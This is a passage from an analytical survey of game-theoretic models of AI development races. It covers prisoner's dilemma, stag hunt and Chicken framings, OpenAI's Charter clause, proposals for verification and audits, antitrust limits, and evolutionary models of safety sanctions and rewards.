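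Askell and colleagues thought their one-round examples were more likely to make readers too pessimistic than too optimistic, because a real race would involve many interactions. But they also wrote that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a one-round game. A company that expects to build the decisive system in the current round has no reason to fear that its rivals will punish it later. On this argument, companies with prisoner's dilemma payoffs end up in something like a stag hunt only if progress is slow enough for them to interact repeatedly.

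When companies move in turn, a company's incentives also depend on how much its rival responds to its conduct. The company has more reason to be careful if its rival tends to match its care or haste. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival that would be careful whatever the company does gives it no such reason.

Askell and colleagues list several ways their model is too simple. Real companies can cooperate to different degrees. They may also defect unintentionally, because they did not foresee the consequences of spending so little on safety. And a company may be unable to tell whether another has kept an agreement, especially a vague one, so there may be no clear breach for it to respond to.

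### Self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals

If all the companies would gain from a better outcome, they should be willing to pay for arrangements that bring it about. Askell and colleagues call this gain the cooperation surplus. In the two-lab example, each lab gains 2 when both move from haste to care. A lab should therefore pay up to 2 for an arrangement that would not otherwise exist and is certain to work, or up to 1 if it has an even chance of working. Each lab would prefer the other to pay.

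The paper gives two examples of attempts at industry self-regulation: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants and helps operators share good practice, and Responsible Care, a programme in the American chemicals industry. The nuclear institute has the better reputation. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can monitor the institute's programme and impose real penalties.

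If this explanation is right, the more successful scheme relies on changed payoffs as well as trust. Two programmes are too few to prove it, since the industries differ in many other ways. The nuclear operators were also not racing one another to invent the reactor, so their success may be weak evidence about companies competing to build a new technology.

### The four strategies

Askell and colleagues thought detailed long-term policies would be premature in 2019. They proposed four broad strategies that they expected to help with at least one of the five factors and to do little harm to the others.

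The paper's first strategy is to promote accurate beliefs about the opportunities for cooperation. Some developers may underestimate the risks, care too much about relative gains, or think their interests conflict more than they do. It also helps if everyone knows that everyone else shares a concern. For example, many people in the field signed the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, and so publicly committed to avoiding an arms race. Hostile language can have the opposite effect and become self-fulfilling. The strategy works best if the companies are in an assurance game but don't realize it. If their interests conflict as much as they think, more accurate beliefs will not make them more willing to cooperate.

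The paper also suggests that companies work together on research and engineering problems, such as creating shared datasets for safety research, methods for formally verifying what AI systems can do, and defences against fake media. Solving safety problems would make it easier for companies to be careful, which would reduce the advantage of skipping precautions. Joint projects would also show each company what the others were working on. But research code is often hard to separate from a company's products, and some systems are risky to share. OpenAI had just tried a compromise with its language model GPT-2, which it released in stages while giving a few research partners earlier access.

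The third strategy is to open more of AI development to outside scrutiny. A company can explain how it decides what to release, let visitors into the lab, or pay outsiders to find flaws in its systems. Askell and colleagues did not want complete openness, for reasons familiar from the earlier debate about open research. They thought openness worked especially well if companies increased it gradually and in response to one another, much as Jervis had advised splitting large transactions into small steps. They also noted that some parties refuse strict rules on autonomous weapons because they could not monitor whether others complied.

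The last strategy is to reward high safety standards and penalise low ones. People can praise or criticise companies. Customers and governments can favour safer products, and the law can forbid some kinds of development. A careful company might get early access to the newest computing hardware. These incentives could improve all five factors at once. They are also the most direct remedy for a prisoner's dilemma, because they change the payoffs.

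### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI had already made an unusual promise in its 2018 Charter. It worried about the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) becoming a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

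Askell and colleagues cited the promise as an example of how companies might avoid a harmful race. In the Oxford model, a trailing team undercuts the leader on safety. A trailing team that kept OpenAI's promise would not do so, and a careful leader would therefore have less to fear from being careful alone. Because the promise covered only safety-conscious projects, it also gave rivals a small reason to become safety-conscious.

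However, the promise was hard to rely on. OpenAI itself would have to decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to success, and the rival might want to hide its progress. The clause did not say what would happen if two careful labs came close at the same time, and it set no penalty for breaking the promise. The Charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have enough influence, so it was committed both to keeping up in the race and to leaving it under certain conditions.

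OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause, together with a cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI's new statement of principles, published in April 2026, did not repeat the clause. In that statement, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reported this as the end of the commitment to step aside, although the Charter on OpenAI's website still included the clause in June.

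Under the Charter, OpenAI would stop competing with a rival that was careful and close to success, even if the rival did nothing in return. The 2026 principles describe working with others without specifying when, and they do not commit OpenAI to stop competing.

### Checking what rivals do

In April 2019, Askell, Brundage, Hadfield and others met at a workshop in San Francisco and began work on a more practical answer to the problem of trust. After a year of writing and editing, this work became *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by 59 authors, most from universities, research institutes and AI companies. In it, Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked how a developer could prove its claims about its own conduct. One of their opening questions was how a developer could verify that its competitors would follow best practice "rather than cut corners to gain an advantage".

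Brundage and colleagues called a claim verifiable if it was precise enough to be proved false and people could bring evidence to bear on it. Many AI companies had published ethical principles by then, but outsiders could rarely check whether the companies followed them. Brundage and colleagues drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the laws, institutions and technology that keep flying safe, not because of its publicity about safety.

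The paper also adapts a definition of trust from the sociologist Diego Gambetta. To trust someone is to think they are likely enough to act beneficially, or at least harmlessly, for cooperation with them to be worth considering. "Likely enough" corresponds to the trust threshold in the two-company game.

Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations on institutions, software and hardware. For institutions, they recommended outside audits, exercises in which a team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, rewards for people who report flaws, and sharing information about accidents. Their software recommendations included keeping records of how a system was built and used, and research on interpreting what it does. For hardware, they suggested that at least one lab measure in detail how much computing power a single project used, so that others could compare such figures.

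Audits are especially useful between competitors, because an independent auditor can examine trade secrets that a company would not show a rival. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is careful, and will be careful itself only if that chance is at least 50 per cent. An auditor passes 90 per cent of careful labs and 20 per cent of hasty ones. If the rival passes, the chance that it is careful rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 75 per cent, and the lab chooses care. If the auditor instead passes 70 per cent of hasty labs, a pass raises the chance only to 46 per cent, and the lab still rushes. A lenient audit may therefore leave the lab's choice unchanged, and a rival that fails a strict audit becomes less trusted than before.

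In the report, Brundage and colleagues presented better verification as a way to reduce the pressure to cut corners, but they did not think it would be enough. Some important claims are impossible to verify, and governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. In 2020 there were also no established methods for auditing AI systems, and it was unclear who would pay for audits.

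An appendix on arms control gives some historical support for the importance of assurance. Brundage and colleagues write that around the turn of the twentieth century, states genuinely wanted mutual restraint on submarines, weapons dropped from the air and poison gas, but failed to maintain it in wartime for various reasons. A state that cannot check on its rivals may assume they are cheating and start to cheat itself. They also note that a state may break an agreement to gain an advantage, in which case verification would help only if the other states could respond in time.

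### The limits that competition law sets

Companies that want to cooperate on safety may run into laws meant to keep them competing. American antitrust law forbids unreasonable restraints on trade, and courts have consistently refused to accept safety as an excuse for such restraints. Brundage and colleagues cite a Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers argued that price competition would make engineering less safe, which the court treated as an attack on the law's basic policy. Companies can still work together in ways that help customers, such as by sharing know-how or developing new products, but they need rules on what information they may exchange.

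Joint safety standards are easier to defend under such laws than agreements to produce less or slow down. In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026). Lawyers warned that coordination between the largest labs might count as an illegal restriction of output (InfoCom, *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that the government consider an exemption for safety work, while Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thought the companies did not need one.

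Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, raised a different objection. According to InfoCom, he thought calls for stricter safety could help the leading labs stay ahead by letting them set the rules for everyone else. Cooperation of that kind could benefit the companies that take part while harming their customers, as an agreement to end a price war can.

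## Effective-altruist strategy writing and the games it named

OpenAI's policy researchers mentioned the stag hunt only in footnotes. By then, effective altruists had been writing about AI races for almost six years, mostly in essays and workshop reports. Some of them named a game, at first the prisoner's dilemma and later the stag hunt, which appeared in lists that also included Chicken.

### Tomasik's race between governments

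Brian Tomasik wrote *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) two months after the Oxford race model appeared, and last revised it in February 2016. The essay is on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent suffering on a vast scale. Tomasik expected governments to eventually control advanced AI, because no powerful military would leave it in private hands. He thought a race between the United States and China was a reasonable possibility, and cited the Oxford model for the claim that racers skimp on safety.

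The only game he named was the prisoner's dilemma. He noted that scholars had sometimes modelled arms races as repeated prisoner's dilemmas with imperfect information. He added that defection can benefit outsiders, as when the police gain from prisoners betraying each other or customers gain from companies competing. He did not think defection would benefit outsiders in a race to build general AI.

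Most of his remedies, such as stronger enforcement through the United Nations and eventually some form of world government, would suit a prisoner's dilemma. Others were meant to reduce fear or change motives. He wanted better verification because a state that cannot check on its rival may end up disarmed while the rival arms. He also hoped for less nationalism, since Americans and Chinese would have no reason to race if neither cared which government won, a condition the Oxford model represents as zero enmity.

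Tomasik quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the American military might try to prevent advanced AI. They thought it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first. They thus ranked racing along with the rival (*d* in the payoff letters used earlier) above holding back alone (*b*). They did not say whether the United States should hold back if it could be sure that its rivals would, so their answer fits both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma.

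Tomasik was not hopeful about treaties. He cited a 1986 study by Ted Greenwood, who found that no arms control agreement had stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and could pursue at the time. If Greenwood was right, signing such an agreement is weak evidence that a state is willing to give up an advantage.

He was even more pessimistic about companies. He thought a race between governments could easily be preferable to a "Wild West race among a dozen private AI developers", in which coordination might be impossible. OpenAI's researchers were later more hopeful about cooperation between companies.

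### Alexander's traps

Scott Alexander published *Meditations on Moloch* on 30 July 2014, about a year and a half before he criticised OpenAI's plans for openness. He used the name of Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, for what he called multipolar traps, in which competitors sacrifice something they value to get ahead but gain no advantage because everyone else does the same. His examples include the prisoner's dilemma, arms races, countries that cut taxes to attract business, and fish farms on a shared lake.

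The fish farms are in a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Suppose there are 1,000 farms, a filter costs each farm $300 a month, and the waste from each farm without a filter costs every farm $1 a month. If all the farms run filters, each pays $300 a month. If none does, each loses $1,000 a month to pollution. But a farm that switches its filter off saves $300 and loses only $1, whatever the other farms do, so even a farmer who trusted all the others to run their filters would switch off.

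Alexander therefore put his hope in a "Gardener", a power that stands above the competitors and optimises for human values, rather than in reassurance among them.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, called this too pessimistic. It said that Alexander seemed to assume people are entirely selfish, and suggested that making them 95 per cent selfish would mostly solve the problem. We can test this by having each farmer count a dollar lost by another farm as five cents of his own. Switching off his filter costs the other 999 farms $999, which he counts as about $50. He still gains about $249, so he switches it off. If the filter cost only $40, the same concern would make him keep it running.

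In both cases, the farmer's choice is independent of what he expects the other farms to do. A little goodwill turns this prisoner's dilemma into a situation where everyone cooperates whether or not they trust the others. For the lake to be an assurance game, a filter would have to be worth more when the other farms run theirs, for example because the fish survive only if the whole lake is clean. People who want to do good are therefore in an assurance game only if one party's care makes another's more valuable.

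### The Foresight Institute's workshops

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technologies, held yearly meetings on strategy for artificial general intelligence. Staff from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain took part in 2018, along with researchers from Oxford. That meeting led to a white paper, *Artificial General Intelligence: Coordination & Great Powers*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, including Stuart Armstrong, who had co-developed the Oxford race model.

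Duettmann and colleagues thought an AGI race might be harder to manage than the nuclear race. AI promises profit, while a nuclear attack is seldom attractive in itself. AI development was also becoming cheaper, whereas nuclear weapons are so expensive that few besides governments can build them. Satellites can watch nuclear sites, but a dangerous AI project is hard to tell from a harmless one.

Effective-altruist strategy writing also described a difficulty that is worst for a trustworthy developer. A developer close to finishing may assure its rivals that its AI is safe and will benefit everyone, but it cannot easily prove this, and its rivals may not share its idea of a benefit. As it gets closer, they have more reason to stop it, perhaps by force, so it needs to reassure them more but is less likely to succeed.

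The white paper cites a 2017 survey by Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, that identified 45 projects trying to build AGI, many of them linked by joint work or shared staff. Duettmann and colleagues took this as a sign that the field was fairly cooperative, but they also noted that developers had different motives, including profit, curiosity and doing good, and would need different incentives to cooperate.

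Their main advice was to cooperate early on practical, low-stakes matters as a precedent for later. This builds useful habits and institutions, but it is a limited test of trust, because a rival with little to gain from cheating may behave well for years and still cheat when there is a lot to gain. Duettmann and colleagues had a similar worry about social norms, which people usually follow when little is at stake. They thought it unclear how well norms would work when the stakes are high and nobody can learn from mistakes.

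The next meeting, held in San Francisco on 20 June 2019, aimed to recast adversarial topics in cooperative terms. Its report, *Artificial General Intelligence: Toward Cooperation*, by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, mentions neither the stag hunt nor the prisoner's dilemma. Brian Tse, of the Oxford governance centre, proposed working with Chinese and foreign AI developers more than with their governments. He argued that AI researchers in different countries shared methods and values and could keep talking while states quarrelled. He suggested partnerships between labs, industry groups and networks of experts. He quoted cooperative statements by President Xi Jinping and the head of the technology company Baidu as evidence that China was willing, though neither man risked much by making them.

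Another session came closer to the logic of an assurance game. Jeffrey Ladish discussed the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when the United States built up its arsenal because poor intelligence led it to believe it was behind. He thought AI could help states avoid such mistakes by monitoring one another. It could also make weapons faster and stealthier, leaving leaders less time to check a warning before acting.

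### Greed and fear in Clifton's agenda

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, set the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the stag hunt side by side. Jesse Clifton wrote this research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which published it in January 2020. He took a definition from the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache that covers all three games. In the payoff letters of the two-lab example, a game between two players is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

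- *a* > *d*, so mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection;
- *a* > *b*, so mutual cooperation is better than cooperating alone;
- 2*a* > *b* + *c*, so mutual cooperation is better than an even chance of exploiting the other player or being exploited;
- *c* > *a* or *d* > *b*, so a player has at least one reason to defect.

Clifton called *c* − *a* "greed", the gain from exploiting a cooperator. He called *d* − *b* "fear", the loss from cooperating with a defector. His examples combine greed and fear in three ways.

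| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (*a*) | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Cooperate alone (*b*) | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Defect alone (*c*) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect (*d*) | −2 | −10 | 1 |
| Greed (*c* − *a*) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Fear (*d* − *b*) | 1 | −9 | 1 |

Players in the prisoner's dilemma have both fear and greed as reasons to defect. In the stag hunt they have only fear, and in Chicken only greed. (Clifton's numbers for Chicken narrowly miss the third condition, since 2*a* and *b* + *c* are both zero.) The trust threshold in a stag hunt is fear / (fear − greed). Clifton's stag hunt has the same payoffs as the first two-lab example, so its threshold is also one half.

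Clifton counted the arms race, modelled as a prisoner's dilemma, among the most prominent uses of such games in international politics. He explained that neither side wants to disarm while the other builds up, but this fear is equally present in a stag hunt. Showing that an arms race is a prisoner's dilemma also requires evidence of greed, meaning that each side would build up even if it knew the other was disarming.

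### Why Chicken needs different remedies

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. Swerving is cooperation, and if neither driver swerves, they crash. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other does not. In the third, each driver chooses at random. With Clifton's payoffs, each then swerves 90 per cent of the time and they crash 1 per cent of the time. That risk is enough to cancel what a driver gains by driving straight on.

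In Chicken, trust has the opposite effect to the one in a stag hunt. A player who is 95 per cent sure that the other will swerve expects a payoff of 0.45 from driving on and −0.05 from swerving, so the better choice is to drive on. At 80 per cent, the expected payoffs are −1.2 from driving on and −0.2 from swerving, so the better choice is to swerve. If AI developers were playing Chicken, a lab's promise to be careful would encourage its rival to take risks.

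A Chicken player also gains by committing first. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other's only sensible choice is to swerve. Clifton worried about "commitment races", in which AI systems, or the people in charge of them, rush to commit to threats before the other side does. If both sides commit at once, both may carry out their threats.

Transparency may let a country notice a rival's doomsday device before the rival finishes it. But it also makes threats more effective, because a commitment like throwing out the steering wheel in a game of Chicken works only if the other driver can see it. Inspection, which Jervis recommended for states that are ready to cooperate, could therefore make a commitment race worse.

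Clifton's remedy was for two parties who want the same prize to make more careful commitments. Each could commit to doing damage only if the other rejects a particular split, rather than threatening damage unless it gets everything. If both use the same rule to choose the split, and that split gives each more than it would expect from playing Chicken, both should accept and neither should carry out its threat. Clifton acknowledged that this fails if they use different rules or estimate the payoffs differently.

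### Conflict between AI systems

Although Clifton used these familiar games, his main subject was how to prevent disastrous conflict between powerful AI systems, or between people who rely on them, rather than how much companies spend on safety. An AI could do exactly what its owner wants and still fight another AI or carry out a threat against it.

He drew much of his theory from research on war. The political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational states might fight when both would be better off with a settlement. They may be unable to commit to its terms, they may have private information about their strength and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to divide what they are fighting over.

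Clifton used an example to show why the last reason is weaker than it looks. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 10 to each, each would lose 2 by fighting, and the first country has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. If they fight, their expected payoffs are 4 and 2. If they instead trust a simulator that awards the territory to the first country 60 per cent of the time, their expected payoffs are 6 and 4. The countries would still have to agree on the odds and make the loser accept the result.

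AI might help with the second task. In one model that Clifton discussed, each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program that can read the other's source code. A program can be written to cooperate if the other is an exact copy of itself and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another. A player who submits it never cooperates alone, and so doesn't need to trust the other player. Human managers cannot inspect one another's intentions in this way. Clifton warned that even a machine's behavior may differ from what its code specifies.

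He was cautious about the games because many real interactions involve private information and long negotiations that a table of four outcomes leaves out. He also noted the argument that some Cold War strategists had done harm by applying idealised models of rationality too naively.

### Aldana's four games

In *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, the student Ehrik Aldana asked which of these games fits AI. Aldana had encountered the subject in a seminar taught by Allan Dafoe, who advised the essay. The Yale Review of International Studies posted it on 3 June 2018, two months before Dafoe released his research agenda. Aldana's players are the United States and China, and each decides whether to join an international regime that sets and enforces safety standards or to defect from it.

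Aldana started from the premise that actors have "varying and uncertain preferences for coordination", and therefore considered four games and what would put the two states in each. Thegames were the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken, the stag hunt and Deadlock, in which both states would rather defect together than cooperate. Deadlock fails the first of Clifton's conditions, and it is not a problem of trust, because neither state wants the agreement.

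The variables that select the game are each state's beliefs about five things: the benefit of a good AI, the harm from a bad one, the chance of each if it works alone, the chance of each under the regime, and its share of the regime's benefits. Aldana combined them into payoffs that reduce to three quantities. Let *a* be the expected value of the regime when both cooperate, *V* the expected value of a state's own separate project (benefits minus harms), and *H* the expected harm to that state from its rival's project. Then

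- *b* = *a* − *H* if the state cooperates alone;
- *c* = *a* + *V* if it defects alone, because it secretly runs its own project and still collects its share from the regime;
- *d* = *V* − *H* if both defect.

If the regime is worth having (*a* is above zero), the value of a state's own project determines its game.

| Value of own project (*V*) | The state's order of outcomes, best to worst | Game |
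|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Cooperating is better whatever the rival does | None of the four |
| Between 0 and *a* | *c*, *a*, *b*, *d* | Chicken |
| Between *a* and *a* + *H* | *c*, *a*, *d*, *b* | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above *a* + *H* | *c*, *d*, *a*, *b* | Deadlock |

The stag hunt is missing because a state has stag hunt preferences only if it would not add its own project to the regime but would choose that project over the regime. This is possible only if the regime has negative value. The problem also appears in Aldana's numerical example of a stag hunt, where each state does better by cooperating whatever the other does, even though Aldana's definition ranks mutual defection above cooperating alone. Aldana also wrote that cooperation is the dominant strategy in a stag hunt, which leaves out the fear that the other state will defect, the source of the game's difficulty.

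The cause is the assumption that a state that cheats keeps its share. If one defection instead ends the regime for both states, the defector gets only *V* and the state that cooperated gets −*H*. The order becomes *a*, *c*, *d*, *b* whenever *V* is between 0 and *a*, so every case that was Chicken becomes a stag hunt. In Aldana's example of Chicken, where *a* is 3.6, *V* is 0.5 and *H* is 4.5, the trust threshold after this change is only 14 per cent. Whether two states face Chicken or an assurance game can therefore depend on how an agreement treats those who break it.

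Aldana thought it essential to know which game states were playing before choosing a policy. In a prisoner's dilemma, states should concentrate on enforcement, and one of them might signal restraint by banning AI weapons at home. In a stag hunt, leaders should negotiate and convince rivals of their peaceful intent before the opportunity passes. Aldana expected Chicken to be rare, because states developing a technology have repeated chances to coordinate.

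Another policy is to change the game by persuading leaders or the public that AI could be catastrophic. In the Chicken example, each state values a good AI at 10 and puts the harm from a bad one at 9. If the perceived harm rises to 11, *V* falls to −0.5 and each state does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. This removes the dilemma without increasing trust, as the cheap filter did for the fish farms.

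Aldana conceded that states could hardly put numbers on such beliefs, and that a third power might enter the race. Aldana also began with uncertain preferences but then assumed in the games that each state knows the other's preferences perfectly. A state that did not know whether its rival was in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma would face the problem Kydd studied, which Aldana's four tables leave out.

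### Listing the stag hunt and arguing for it

Aldana called the stag hunt the most desirable of the four games, but did not claim that the United States and China were in one. Clifton used the stag hunt to illustrate a definition. Tomasik and Alexander took a position on what drives races, and both described races in terms of the prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman argued for the stag hunt in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), almost five years after Clifton's agenda. They concluded that a race between states to build artificial superintelligence is "a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma". A trust dilemma is another name for an assurance game. They assumed that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. These assumptions might lead the United States to race, but Katzke and Futerman argued that they make racing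 self-defeating, because a race raises the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy.

Each assumption supports a different part of the assurance game. A state that puts survival first would rather have nobody race than race alone and risk war or an AI it cannot control, so it ranks *a* above *c*. If a rival's superintelligence would leave it defenceless, it may still prefer both sides racing to holding back alone, which puts *d* above *b*. But if it thought a race on both sides was almost certain to end in disaster, *d* could fall below *b*, and it would do better to hold back whatever its rival did. The argument also depends on states recognising these dangers, because a government confident of controlling its own AI could still rank *c* first.

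## Evolutionary models of the race, 2019 to 2020

Katzke and Futerman's case for the stag hunt depends on how much a racing state would suffer from the disaster it caused. A group of computer scientists had already built a model in which that harm can vary. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts set out a plan for the model in 2019 in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*. They objected that the Oxford race model did not show how teams change their behaviour over time, or how rewards and penalties might make them more careful.

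### The race game

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built the basic model. Two teams race to complete *W* rounds of development. A SAFE team pays a cost *c* in each round and moves forward one step. An UNSAFE team pays nothing and moves forward *s* steps, so it needs only *W*/*s* rounds. In every round the teams divide a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize *B*, which they split if they tie. If an unsafe team wins or ties, it loses everything with probability *r*. (Here *b* and *c* are a benefit and a cost, not the payoffs that those letters stood for earlier.)

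Evolutionary game theory studies a population of players who tend to copy those earning more and occasionally try something else at random. It predicts which behaviour will become common without assuming that players anticipate what their rivals will do.

The follow-up by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, uses a simplified version of the game that leaves out the chance that others catch an unsafe team and refuse its products. The average payoffs per round are as follows.

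| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team always safe | *b*/2 − *c* + *B*/2*W* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| Team always unsafe | (1 − *r*)(*sb*/(*s* + 1) + *sB*/*W*) | (1 − *r*)(*b*/2 + *sB*/2*W*) |

### Three games in one model

With the values that Han and colleagues used most often (*b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *B* = 10,000 and *W* = 100), two safe teams get 51 each, of which 50 comes from the prize. A safe team gets 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets 152.4(1 − *r*) against a safe rival and 77(1 − *r*) against an unsafe one.

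The type of game depends on *r*. Below about 0.34, it is the game Aldana called Deadlock, in which both teams earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe. From 0.34 to 0.67 it is a prisoner's dilemma, and from 0.67 to 0.99 it is an assurance game. Above 0.99, a team does better by being safe whatever its rival does.

| Risk *r* | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Game | Trust threshold |
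|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 121.9 | 61.6 | Deadlock | none |
| 0.5 | 76.2 | 38.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | none |
| 0.7 | 45.7 | 23.1 | Assurance game | 81% |
| 0.8 | 30.5 | 15.4 | Assurance game | 42% |
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.7 | Assurance game | 17% |

In a population of teams, the trust threshold becomes a tipping point. At a risk of 0.8, if safe teams make up more than 42 per cent of the population, they earn more than unsafe teams and others copy them. Below that share, unsafe behaviour spreads.

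Han and colleagues divided the range differently. In a short race with a large prize, a wholly safe population earns more than a wholly unsafe one when *r* > 1 − 1/*s*, and safety is risk-dominant when *r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). For *s* = 1.5, these boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues called the range below 0.33 the innovation zone, from 0.33 to 0.78 the dilemma zone, and above 0.78 the compliance zone.

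The prisoner's dilemma gives way to the assurance game at a risk of about 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67, which is inside Han and colleagues' dilemma zone. The zone contains the whole prisoner's dilemma and the part of the assurance game in which the threshold is above one half. Han and colleagues recommended regulation throughout the zone. But at a risk of 0.7, two teams that were each sure the other would be safe would both be safe without regulation, whereas at 0.5 they would not. A policymaker who knew only that the race was in the dilemma zone therefore could not tell whether reassurance would help.

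All these ranges assume that a team is either always safe or always unsafe. A team that could cut corners occasionally would need only two unsafe rounds to finish in 99 rounds instead of 100 and beat a rival that was always safe. If the risk grows in proportion to the number of unsafe rounds, as Han and colleagues assume, those two rounds carry a risk of only about a fiftieth of *r*. The temptation to exploit a safe rival then returns even when *r* is 0.9, unless the rival notices in time and responds.

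### Who bears the disaster

The probability *r* measures the danger to the developer, which need not match the danger to everyone else. If an unsafe winner causes a disaster nine times out of ten but loses only a third of its earnings when it does, its average payoff is the same as if *r* were 0.3, and both teams gain from haste. If it loses half, the equivalent *r* is 0.45 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The game is an assurance game only if the winner loses about three quarters or more. The disaster is equally likely in each case, so whether the race is an assurance game depends on how much of the harm falls on the developer that causes it.

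Han and colleagues justified placing the risk on the developer by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons, which generally do not endanger the country that owns them, and with climate change, where everyone shares the risk. Their assumption suits an AI that its makers cannot control, but it is less suited to the harms to outsiders that Askell and colleagues described.

Whether the disaster also hits the safe rival matters much less in this model. Han and colleagues tried versions in which the safe team also loses some or all of its earnings, and found little difference in short races. By the time the disaster happens, the safe team has already lost the prize, so it can lose only its earnings of 0.6 a round. A rival's loss also doesn't by itself deter the team that causes it.

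The model excludes effects on outsiders. When Han and colleagues call unsafe development the better collective outcome, they mean that the teams' average payoff is higher. At a risk of 0.3, two hasty teams get about 54 each instead of 51. That small gain would hardly justify a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that killed bystanders, so the innovation zone is a range in which haste is good for developers but perhaps for nobody else.

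### More teams and longer races

With five teams instead of two, the top of the dilemma zone rises from 0.78 to 0.94. As Bostrom had argued, a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. The risk at which the race becomes an assurance game also rises, from 0.67 to about 0.87 with the same payoffs, because five safe teams each get only a fifth of the prize, while a single unsafe team would get all of it.

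The length of the race matters too. If it takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, and the teams' payoffs come mostly from their everyday earnings. Han and colleagues added a conditional strategy, which starts safe and then copies whatever the rival did in the previous round. This strategy helped keep unsafe teams rare in long races but made no difference in short ones, because an unsafe team still took the prize. This result supports Askell and colleagues' suspicion that very fast progress would remove the benefits of repeated interaction.

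Han and colleagues found the opposite problem in some long races, where teams stayed safe although all of them would have earned more by taking risks. They concluded that policy should encourage risk-taking in such races. But the problem shrank, and eventually disappeared, when the disaster also hit the other team.

In both versions of the game, any two teams are equally likely to meet. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, by Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), placed the teams in networks instead. A regular grid, in which each team competes with its four neighbours, changed almost nothing. Unsafe behaviour was much less common in networks where a few teams had far more connections than the rest. Cimpeanu and colleagues inferred that a regulator might influence a whole industry through a few well-connected firms.

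### Sanctions and rewards

Han and colleagues then let safe teams change their rivals' speed. A team that punishes slows down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. A team that rewards speeds up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Punishing or rewarding also slows the team that does it.

Punishment worked even when it slowed the punisher as much as the unsafe rival. If a punisher cuts the rival's speed by three quarters, from 1.5 to 0.375, and loses the same amount of speed, it stops making progress, because its own speed was only 1. Punishing is still risk-dominant over being unsafe when the risk is above about 0.56, whereas safety without punishment is risk-dominant only above 0.78. The punisher was going to lose the race anyway, so it sacrifices little, while the unsafe team has to wait much longer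 for its prize. In ordinary social dilemmas, punishment promotes cooperation only when it harms the punisher far less than the offender.

The improvement may not last. Once unsafe teams are gone, punishers earn the same as safe teams that never punish, so the population can drift towards the non-punishers. Unsafe teams can then invade again, and the cycle repeats.

Rewards help only if the receiver gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 1.5 and the receiver gains 3, the boundary falls from 0.78 to about 0.44. Teams that give rewards still stay rare, because a safe team does better by accepting rewards and giving none. In most of the dilemma zone, punishment reduces unsafe behaviour at least as much as rewards do.

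In the innovation zone, strong sanctions that were easy to impose made teams act safely even when they would have earned more by being hasty. Han and colleagues called this over-regulation. Rewards did not cause it, so the researchers recommended rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products. Their case for rewards is weaker if outsiders bear much of the harm, because caution that lowers the teams' earnings may then benefit everyone else.

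### People and language models in the race game

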